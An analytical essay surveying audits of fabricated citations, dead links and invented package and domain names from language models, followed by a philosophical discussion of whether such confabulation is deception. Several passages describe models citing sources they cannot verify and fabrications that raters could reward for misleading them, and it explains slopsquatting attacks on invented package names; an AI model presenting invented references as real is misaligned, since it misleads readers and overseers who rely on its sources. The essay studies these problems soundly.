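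The reply also shows why readers might reasonably keep trusting citations as fakes multiply. If a pollinator loses little by visiting a fake flower and a lot by missing a real one, it does better to keep visiting even when most flowers are fake. If the fakes eat insects, a few may be enough to make it stop. Similarly, a student reading for background loses little from an invented reference, but a doctor choosing a treatment could lose a great deal and should therefore stop relying on unchecked citations at a much lower rate of fabrication.

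### The rise in titles that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure the actual rate of fabricated citations. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 onwards. The papers came from three servers for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The preprint servers were arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

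They searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real works still match nothing, because no index lists them or because software has garbled their titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated hallucination from the overall share of unmatched references, without labelling any single reference as fabricated. That share had been stable until late 2022, so they treated it as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated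 citations in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued through December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, apparently scaled up from the 10% sample.

The method avoids millions of individual judgements, but it assumes that nothing other than language models raised the share of unmatched citations. Slow indexing could also have raised it, because recent papers cite recent work, which indexes cover less well. Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated citations in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern among individual papers. This suggests that language models contributed, though fast-moving fields such as computer science may both use AI more and cite newer work. Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so it misses a real title with invented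 co-authors, and it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, even if nobody can find the work itself.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues found similar timing in their *Lancet* audit and attribute it to the 100 to 200 days between a biomedical paper's submission and its publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the same delay in preprints, which skip most of that wait. They suggest instead that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants that assemble citations automatically, though the only evidence for this is the timing. Such tools should invent fewer references per request than a model working from memory, but people may ask them for many more references.

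Most affected papers contain only a few hallucinated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references could not be matched to a source rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half could not be matched rose by only 0.1. On SSRN, the latter share rose by 2.0 points. Authors who cited hallucinated sources tended to work in small teams and to have published fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, by 62.1% on arXiv and 27.4% in PubMed Central. By 2025 they were publishing about as much as those authors.

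The invented references also shift credit towards prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the names in hallucinated arXiv citations to real people. The people they could match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits how models learn names, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in the training text.

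Existing checks stop only some of these references. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers. But the moderators accept far more papers than they reject, and an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated citations still reached the site. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the journal versions. The real figure may be somewhat lower if some of the remaining citations are to obscure but real works, which an author has no reason to delete.

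Topaz's group found a larger difference between preprints and journals. According to Business News This Week (2026), which reprints a Columbia press release, the rate of fabricated references was 37.2 per 10,000 in preprints on the medical server medRxiv and 16.4 per 10,000 in peer-reviewed articles. If journals remove as few fabricated references as the bioRxiv figures suggest, most of this difference must come from which papers they accept.

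### Audits that check references individually

The *Lancet* audit flagged individual references instead of estimating an excess. Topaz and colleagues checked 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central that were published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. According to CIDRAP, their software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the rest. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which matters because people who write clinical guidelines draw on reviews.

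The software's precision, the share of flagged references that were fabricated, was 91%. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, notes in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that this validation covered 500 records and that the letter gives few details of the method. Excluding false alarms at this rate would remove several hundred references from the total, but false alarms couldn't produce a twelvefold rise unless they had become much more common over time.

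In October 2026, the same group published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* an audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Business News This Week reports that the software checked 21.6 million references with a DOI and flagged 1,135 of them, in 619 papers. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Over the whole period, physics had the highest rate, 25.6 papers per 10,000, and chemistry the lowest, 4.3. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

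In the PNAS audit, 27 papers held more than a third of the flagged references. This is compatible with the thin spread that Zhao and colleagues found, because they were counting papers. Most affected papers can have one or two fabricated references while a few papers contribute a large share of the total. The *Lancet* figures allow the same pattern, since 2,564 papers had one or two fabricated references and the other 246 affected papers could have held up to 37% of all the fabricated references.

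Neither Columbia audit shows that AI produced the fabricated references. Topaz told 林 that the *Lancet* study established the problem but not its cause, and Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) makes the same point about the PNAS study. Paper mills and changes in indexing may also have contributed. Still, the timing makes language models the most likely main cause of the rise.

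These audits found far lower rates than Zhao and colleagues did. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the *Lancet* rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, is about twenty times higher.

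Much of the gap probably comes from references the *Lancet* audit left out. It could check only 97.1 million of 126 million because its method needs a usable identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so invented references are probably concentrated in the remaining 23%. If a little over 1% of those unchecked references were fabricated, the two estimates would agree.

Two studies of computing conferences support this explanation, because they did not require identifiers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. It focused on references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, whose records are unusually complete. Software found 2,950 papers with at least one cited title that it couldn't match, and the researchers then checked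 the references by hand. Only 295 of these papers, a tenth, contained a hallucinated reference, so a simple title search is unreliable by itself. Twenty of the 295 were from 2024 and 275 were from 2025. The researchers regard the count as a lower bound.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked four high-performance computing conferences and found no untraceable citations in the 2021 proceedings but 38 in those of 2025, spread over 13 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate citations. The vast majority of references in these proceedings had no DOI or arXiv number, so an audit that relied on identifiers would have missed them.

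| Audit | References it could check | Papers with at least one fabricated reference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PNAS audit | Those with a DOI, in science, engineering and computing | 1 in 650 |
| *Lancet* audit | Those with a usable identifier, in biomedicine | 1 in 458 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Those mentioning three conferences or arXiv | 1 in 39 |
| Bienz and colleagues | All, at four conferences | 1 in 27 |

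The definitions explain part of the difference. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference if a similar paper existed but at least two important details were wrong, and Bienz and colleagues included reworded titles, so some of the references they counted are corrupted citations of real papers. Computing researchers may also use chatbots more than most researchers do. But in the PNAS audit, computer science had only 11.1 affected papers per 10,000 over the whole period, and definitions and dates alone seem unlikely to account for so large a gap.

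### How a counterfeit source comes to look real

A search for a counterfeit source should find nothing until a published paper cites it. Google Scholar lists works found only in other papers' reference lists, so the counterfeit can then get an entry there. The next writer who searches for the title finds the entry, takes it as confirmation and copies the reference.

Sakai and colleagues found an EMNLP-era paper that cites "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, as an ACL 2024 paper. The conference published no such paper, but Google Scholar had an entry for it and at least one other paper cited it. The researchers who cited it there may have copied the reference from Google Scholar, or from software that imports its records, without using a chatbot. Errors in references to real works spread in the same way. Sakai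 and colleagues describe a wrong arXiv number that was repeated in hundreds of later citations.

Bienz and colleagues found a counterfeit paper under one of the untraceable titles on ResearchGate, a site where researchers can upload papers without review. It had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. It was dated the day of the submission deadline for the conference whose paper cited it, and the same profile later added about 40 similar papers. Bienz and colleagues do not say who uploaded it. The date could be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if someone had created the paper to support the citation.

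Repeated citation makes a counterfeit more convincing than it should be. In the invented example with a likelihood ratio of 3, two writers who found the source independently would raise the reader's odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second writer copied the first, the second citation would add nothing and the reader should stay at 75%. The reader usually can't tell whether the writers worked independently.

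Zhao and colleagues accept a title as real if several papers cite it, so their count misses fabricated citations that have spread far enough. They do find a growing number of Google Scholar entries that appear in reference lists but lead to no real publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

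Zhao and colleagues warn of another feedback loop in which future models learn counterfeit sources from published papers in their training data. The test of 26 models found little sign of this so far.

### How much confidence readers should lose

Most references still lead to real works. Even on SSRN, which had the highest rate in August 2025, the odds were about 50 to 1 that a random reference was not part of the excess, compared with about 370 to 1 in PubMed Central. Inaccurate quotation of real sources was already a larger problem for readers of the medical literature before chatbots. None of the audits suggests that citations in general have become as weak as the invented ratio of 3 would imply.

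But a reader needs to know whether the particular reference in front of her is real. *Real Fakes*, a paper on the epistemology of online misinformation, argues that fakes can undermine knowledge without changing anyone's true beliefs, by weakening the warrant for them. A doctor may be right that a cited trial exists, but if a counterfeit would have convinced her just as easily, the citation alone gives her less reason to believe it. At one counterfeit in 370, this is a minor worry for most purposes. It is serious in parts of the literature where the rate is much higher, and she may not know that her reference comes from one of them.

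Other references in the same list can help a reader judge whether a citation is real. Sakai and colleagues found 77 papers with four or more unmatched titles, and in 59 of them at least one of those titles was a hallucination, so a reader who discovers one invented reference has good reason to check the rest. The author's record is a worse guide. Less experienced authors cite more counterfeits on average, but most of their references are real, so a reader who distrusted newcomers would mostly penalise people who cited honestly.

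Fabrication has probably done more damage to the assumption that somebody has read the source. Nobody can have read a fabricated source, and an author who took one from a chatbot probably took other references from the same answer. Many of those will be real papers that the author never opened. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers also favour prominent researchers, as one would expect if a model had suggested many of them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

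## Web addresses that lead nowhere or to someone else's page

An invented web address is much easier to catch than an invented paper, because a reader has to search for a paper but can click on an address and see within seconds whether anything is there. However, anyone can register an unused domain name cheaply and put a page on it, whereas nobody can add an article to a 2019 volume of *Nature*. An address that led nowhere when a chatbot produced it may therefore lead somewhere a month later.

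### Which part of the address goes wrong

A web address has a domain, which identifies the website, and usually a path, which identifies a page on that site. The path of a news story might contain a section name, a date and a few words from the headline. Many paths end in an identifier, such as an article number or a DOI.

Every link to a newspaper's articles contains the newspaper's domain, but the path to each article is arbitrary, so models should tend to get the domain right and the path wrong. *Secure or Suspect* (2025), a test of coding models, found this pattern in addresses for software written in the Go language. The models correctly placed most of the software on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, but they invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave.

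A wrong address is more likely to open a real page when most of the site's possible addresses are in use. A made-up headline almost never matches a real page, so the link produces an error, but a made-up number often matches an existing record. PubMed has assigned most of the numbers in its range, so a plausible one usually opens a real but unrelated paper. Most of the DOIs on GPT-4o's invented references also opened real but unrelated papers.

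Which part of the address is wrong also determines who could put a page there. If the domain belongs to a real newspaper, only the newspaper can add the page, but anyone can register an invented domain.

### Invented, vanished and unsupporting pages

An address that leads to an error page may have worked once, so the error alone doesn't prove that a model made the address up. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a Pew estimate that a quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 are gone, and a 2014 finding that over 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked.

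They look up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages saved since the 1990s, to separate invented addresses from vanished pages. They class a link as *stale* if the archive holds a copy from any date, since the page once existed, and as *hallucinated* if it holds none.

They call the resulting figures a lower bound, but that is doubtful. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that nobody saved counts as invented. They also treat a link as dead if the server doesn't respond in time, which can happen with a working page. Some errors lower the figures instead. Many sites redirect visitors from a nonexistent path to the home page, so an invented address there passes as live.

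If an archive has no copy of a page, a reader can search for the page's title, which may turn up the same page at a new address. Researchers who have a log of the chatbot's searches can also check whether the address was among the results. If it was, the page probably existed when the search engine indexed it.

Neither method helps with a live page that does not contain the claim, because catching that requires reading the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes software that does this for reports by research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long answer. The software splits each report into claim-link pairs, fetches each linked page and scores the pair.

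### Audits of links in chatbot answers

The newest audit, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses real conversations. 613 users requested their chat histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, as European data protection law allows, and donated 171,264 conversations. The answers that drew on a web search contained 183,738 links. About 86% of these opened, 10% gave no clear result, for instance because the site blocked automated visits, and 1.5% were dead but archived. The researchers classed the 1.9% that were dead with no archived copy as hallucinated.

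Even 1.9% is probably too high an estimate of the share of invented links. Of the 3,482 links in that group, 97% had appeared in the search results the chatbot received, so most of them probably led to real pages that vanished before anyone archived them. The other 95 are more likely to have been invented, and they make up about one in 1,900 of all the links.

That rate is very low, but it covers only answers for which the chatbot searched, which were about 6% of ChatGPT's answers in the donated data. The audit excludes answers written without a search, in which the model has to produce any address from memory.

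Rao and colleagues found higher rates in slightly older systems. They checked links from ten models and research agents that had answered 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's links were dead with no archived copy. Five of the ten show how the two kinds of dead link can diverge:

| System | Dead links | No archived copy | Archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
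| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The last column gives a clue to the links' origin. A system that copies addresses from a search index will sometimes copy one for a page that no longer exists. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o Search Preview, produced roughly 110 dead links, none of them to a page that had once existed. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without basing them on search results, though they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

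They also report that research agents hallucinate links more often than models that run a single search, at rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. This is weak evidence about research agents in general because only two were tested, and Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of their links, at about 113 per question. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the single-search models.

In a larger test, three models answered expert questions in 32 fields and gave 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead for either reason. The rate varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

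Most of these failures are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that tests a link and consults the archive, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including GPT-5.1, which had started at 16.0%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. The experiment measured only whether links opened, so a model could succeed by replacing a dead link with a live page that did not support its claim.

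### News answers in 2025 and what has changed

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools fabricated links and cited copies of articles on other sites, and that a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citation. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken addresses.

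In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. The sourcing figure was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), sourcing problems included missing, misleading and incorrect attribution, so an answer with a working link could still be counted as having one.

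Answers improved somewhat even within 2025. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers had significant issues in a BBC study that February, compared with 37% in the October study. The 37% presumably covers only the BBC's share of the answers, since the October study's overall figure was 45%.

Broken links seem to have become much less common since the Tow Center's test. In the donated conversations, only 5 of Grok's 1,950 links were dead with no archived copy. The Tow Center counted responses rather than links and asked only about news, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The donated data also contain no Gemini conversations, although Gemini did badly in both 2025 tests.

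There is less evidence of progress in whether the cited pages support the claims. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Amani and colleagues found that the link directly after a claim supported it for 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the system. The two figures aren't comparable. The second is also not a success rate for links, because many claims had no link of their own. Often the support was on another page that the answer cited, or on one that the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% of claims had no support in any page the search returned.

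Deciding whether a page supports a claim is much harder than checking whether it opens. A language model made these judgements. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 93% of a sample of only 30 cases, but the annotators agreed with one another in just 78%.

### How someone can occupy an invented name

The clearest evidence of what happens to invented names comes from software packages, which are pieces of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it often names packages to install, and some of them do not exist. Anyone can upload a package under an unused name, subject to the registry's rules. An attacker can therefore find out which names models tend to invent, register one and wait for a programmer to install it on a model's advice. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation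 coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of invented package names in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, which contained 205,474 invented names in all. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models with the same prompts and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0%. Commercial models had barely improved, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, was now level with them at 4.8%.

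All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one could target users of several companies' products. More than half of these names differ by one character from the name of a real package, so they resemble corrupted references. The consequences are worse, because a computer installs whatever is registered under the exact name it receives, while a reader can usually find a paper despite a misspelt title.

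Attackers don't seem to have exploited many of these names so far. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later. At least one contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. He had accidentally left his list of the shared names public for those six months, so he could test whether publication attracts attackers. About 1% of names were registered whether or not they were listed, though the study could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

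Web domains are open to the same tactic. For *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, researchers at Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models. The models invented about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered. The researchers also put high-risk domains on a watchlist and saw attackers register some of them 18 to 51 days later. In one case, the attacker had used an AI coding assistant to help build a fake login site.

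These numbers don't show how often ordinary users receive an invented domain, because the researchers designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses in the models. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) distinguishes natural inventions from those that a leading question induces. It's also unclear whether the attackers got the names from a model. Criminals were registering plausible variations on company names long before chatbots existed, and with so many predictions, some would match by coincidence. Unit 42 describes a threat that its parent company sells protection against.

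### A falsehood that gains an author later

Suppose a model recommends a nonexistent package on Monday, and on Friday someone uploads malware under that name. The recommendation was false from the start, but nobody meant it to mislead. After the upload, it leads programmers to a counterfeit that the uploader wants them to mistake for a legitimate package. The uploader intends to deceive them but may never communicate with them, and the misleading recommendation comes from a model that has no part in the plan.

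The *Varghese* opinions were also written after the citation to them, but they could not make the citation true because no court had issued the decision. Uploading a package, however, does make it exist. If the model later recommends the same package name, the reference is no longer fabricated, even though the model may have produced the name exactly as it did before.

Churilov would not count the Saturday answer as a hallucination, because the package existed when the model named it. *Importing Phantoms* would, because it includes any package first registered after the model's training data ends. Churilov's rule is the right one for deciding whether a reference is fabricated. The *Importing Phantoms* rule is a better guide to whether it is confabulated, since a model without search cannot have learned of a package that did not exist when its training data ended.

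Some software tries to catch invented names by looking them up in a registry. It would flag a name that nobody has registered but approve the same name after an attacker registers it, which is when using it becomes dangerous. This problem may already be common with small models that people run on their own computers. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names those models hallucinate already exist on PyPI, either as low-quality packages occupying the name or as lookalikes of real packages.

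## Whether deception requires an intention to deceive

When a language model invents a package name and an attacker uploads malware under it, the attacker means to deceive programmers. The model also misleads them by recommending the name, but many philosophers would deny that it deceives them, because they think deception has to be intentional. If these philosophers are right, a fabricated citation is deceptive only if its producer meant to mislead, and it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend that.

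### The intentional account

In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, James Edwin Mahon compares the main definitions of deception. He starts with the dictionary definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, and finds it too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive whoever saw it, and so would a speaker who is honestly wrong. In his example, Steffi mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her.

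The *intentional account* of deception excludes these cases. In its traditional form, it holds that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The attempt must succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception.

Thomas Carson, in a 2010 book on lying, considers a weaker condition, under which the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under the weaker condition but not under the traditional definition. Mahon's own proposal is stricter in another way, because it requires the deceiver to bring about the misleading evidence. Under it, Andrew deceives Ben about vampires if he writes a book for that purpose and gets Ben to read it, but not if he gets Ben to read somebody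 else's book.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive" does not require deception to be intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a person deceives another by causing or allowing them to acquire or keep a false belief, or to lose or fail to acquire a true one. Under that definition, deception occurs whenever a reader believes a fabricated citation. Carson would say only that the citation misleads the reader, because he uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention.

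The traditional definition yields a short argument about language models:

1. To deceive is intentionally to cause a belief that one takes to be false.
2. A model that confabulates a source neither takes the source to be absent nor aims at the reader's belief.
3. So a confabulated source does not deceive, although it misleads.

The argument is valid, and either half of premise 2 would be enough for the conclusion. Under Carson's weaker condition, however, the conclusion depends on whether the model aims to influence what the reader believes. A model with no view about whether the source exists is in the same position as Michael with the bridge.

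Premise 2 is also partly true by definition, since "confabulated" already means that nothing in the process aimed to mislead. The argument therefore shows only that models' fabricated citations are innocent if they are confabulated, and looking at a citation is not enough to establish that it was confabulated.

### Six test cases

These cases are useful for comparing the definitions. Suppose that in each one the reader believes the cited source exists.

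- *The scholar* misremembers the title of a paper she read years ago, so her reference matches nothing.
- *The student* has no source for a claim and invents a footnote.
- *The pattern completer* is a model that continues a passage with a well-formed reference to a paper that does not exist.
- *The quota filler* is a model whose user has demanded ten references. It finds six and makes up four.
- *The doubting model* writes in its reasoning (the working text that some models produce before an answer) that it cannot verify a source, then cites it anyway.
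- *The lawyer* files a citation that a chatbot gave him, without looking it up.

The intentional account handles the two simplest cases well. The scholar believes what she wrote, so she misleads without deceiving. The student deceives because he knows that his source does not exist and wants the person marking his essay to think it does.

The doubting model can't verify the source, which is different from believing that it doesn't exist. If its written reasoning reflects what it takes to be true, which is an empirical question, the model meets Carson's weaker condition but not the traditional one. Under either condition, it deceives only if it also intends the reader to believe that the source exists.

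Whether the lawyer deceives the judge depends on which of the citation's claims is in question. If he trusts the chatbot, he believes that the case exists and is as honest about that as the scholar. But citing a case also implies having consulted it, and he knows that he has not. If he wants the judge to think he has read it, he deceives her about that, even if the case turns out to be real. Philosophers call a true statement meant to suggest something false a *palter*, as when an academic books a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a wealthy physician. A correct reference to an unread case can also be a palter.

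### Animals that deceive without intentions

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males they attract. Fireflies very probably do not form intentions about what other fireflies believe, yet biologists routinely call this deception. If biologists are using the word literally, premise 1 is false.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that a good definition should cover both fireflies and human liars. It must also distinguish deception from error. The intentional account does this by requiring an intention to deceive, but a definition that covers fireflies needs a criterion other than intention.

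In Brian Skyrms's account, as Artiga and Paternotte reconstruct it, a signal is deceptive if it carries misinformation and signals of its type systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a false state or lowers the probability of a true one. In the earlier example, a citation raises a reader's confidence that a claim has a supporting source from 50% to 98.9%. If there is no such source, the citation carries about 0.98 bits of misinformation on Skyrms's logarithmic measure. An honest scholar's mistake could carry exactly as much, so only the systematic benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver can distinguish deception from the mistake.

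Artiga and Paternotte reject these conditions because some lies help the hearer, and some of those also leave the teller worse off. They propose a *functional account of deception*, under which something is deceptive if its function is to misinform and it succeeds. Its function is the effect that explains why things of its kind exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is why animals have them. When a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near, the call misinforms the group. Such calls persist in the species because of the times they are right, so this one is an error, not deception. A human lie gets its function from the speaker's intention, so the student's footnote is deceptive on this account too.

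Fallis similarly defines disinformation as misleading information whose function is to mislead. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, builds on both accounts and argues that people can also deceive without intending to. He distinguishes the function of deceptive behaviour from its result. For example, the function of the firefly's flash is to mislead, and the result is a meal. A person may want the result without knowing that it depends on misleading anyone.

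Krstić's main example is the women of Renaissance Venice who used the plant belladonna to dilate their pupils because they thought large pupils were beautiful. He cites research suggesting that large pupils attract people because they are a sign of sexual arousal. If so, the women were giving a false signal, but they couldn't have intended to, because nobody knew this at the time. The example is less convincing than the fireflies, because an admirer might have responded to large pupils without forming any belief about arousal, in which case nobody was misled.

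Krstić does not want to count honest mistakes as deception. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing they were there, and later wrote that he had deceived his son. Krstić replies that Mele was trying to inform his son and misled him by mistake. The scholar, too, was trying to inform and misled by mistake.

### What explains the invented references

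On the functional account, a language model that completes patterns deceives only if it invents references partly because they mislead people. Whether it does depends on how developers trained it.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and it produces false references because it can't tell them from true ones. No reader is involved at that stage, so past success at fooling people can't explain why the model produces them. They are a regular by-product of a process that is working as designed, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

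The benchmark scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise leads to the same answer. Only correct guesses earn points, so they are the reason a habit of guessing persists. The wrong guesses resemble the capuchin's mistaken alarm.

Human ratings could change the answer. Suppose that raters preferred answers with references and never looked any of them up. If they would have marked an answer down had they known its references were invented, then the inventions were rewarded because they misled the raters, just as the firefly's flash gets her a meal because it misleads her prey. A developer could test for this by training one copy of a model on ratings from people who check every reference and another on ratings from people who check none. If the second copy invented more references than it had before this training, and the first copy did not, that would be good evidence that the inventions had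 acquired the function of misleading. It would not be enough for the second copy to keep inventing references as before, because the ratings might only have failed to remove a tendency from pretraining.

Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that causes part of an animal population to misuse an existing signal. They call this a collective error, because the signal's misleading effect played no part in the mutation's spread. Gregory McWhirter, whose definition they criticise, would call it deception if it also benefited the senders and harmed the receivers, since his test for misuse is only whether some senders use a signal differently from the rest of the population. The case resembles the arrival of chatbots, which began to use citations differently from most human writers. On Artiga and Paternotte's view, this was not deception at the start, but it could become deception if developers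 kept certain models because their fabricated citations convinced people. This wouldn't need to take long, because they think a function can come from recent selection.

### The reply that such cases only mislead

Defenders of the intentional account can accept everything biologists have found about fireflies and still say that the flash misleads without deceiving. *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) accepts that people sometimes say "deception" when a false belief was caused inadvertently, but argues that philosophers need finer distinctions. Krstić, who rejects the intentional account, agrees that everyday speech proves little. Someone who says "my eyes deceived me" is talking about their eyes as if they were another person.

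Artiga and Paternotte answer that a definition should, other things being equal, fit what scientists and ordinary people call deception, since most researchers are unlikely to be deeply confused about their own subject. They add that a definition covering both intentional and unintentional deception is useful for studying monkeys, whose intentions are hard to establish. They point out that altruism and cooperation also have evolutionary counterparts.

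The comparison with altruism seems to help their opponents at least as much. Biologists call a worker bee altruistic because she helps the queen reproduce instead of reproducing herself. They don't suppose she means well, and nobody concludes from this that human kindness requires no motive. Biologists can likewise use "deception" in their own sense without confusion, but that doesn't show that humans can deceive without intending to.

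Philosophers have not settled whether deception requires an intention to deceive. In *Unintentional deception still deceives*, a reply to a critic of his work on deception in clinical practice, Hardman (2023) concedes that his original definition was too broad but refuses to narrow it by requiring an intention. *Deception as mimicry* refines the functional theory of deception in response to other objections, and argues that game-theoretic approaches go wrong partly because they concentrate on signals. This criticism matters for camouflage, which may not be a signal, but not for citations, which clearly are signals.

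The animal examples therefore do not refute premise 1, but they show that a second concept is useful. We can use the intentional account to decide whether to treat someone like the scholar or like the student. The functional account identifies habits that persist because they fool people. Such a habit will probably continue as long as it is rewarded, whatever anyone intends.

### What it would take for a model to intend something

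Premise 2 assumes that it makes sense to ask what a model takes to be true and what it aims at. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define both in terms of behaviour, which offers one way to answer without looking inside the model. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as it would after observing that it was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is part of why it acted, so that some other action would have served it at least as well if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Their definition of deception combines these ideas and, like Carson's weaker condition, requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim.

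A student who invents a footnote intends the marker to believe that the source exists, because the student could have left the footnote out if the marker were certain to believe this anyway. A model that is only continuing a familiar pattern has no such intention, since it would write the reference whatever its reader was going to believe.

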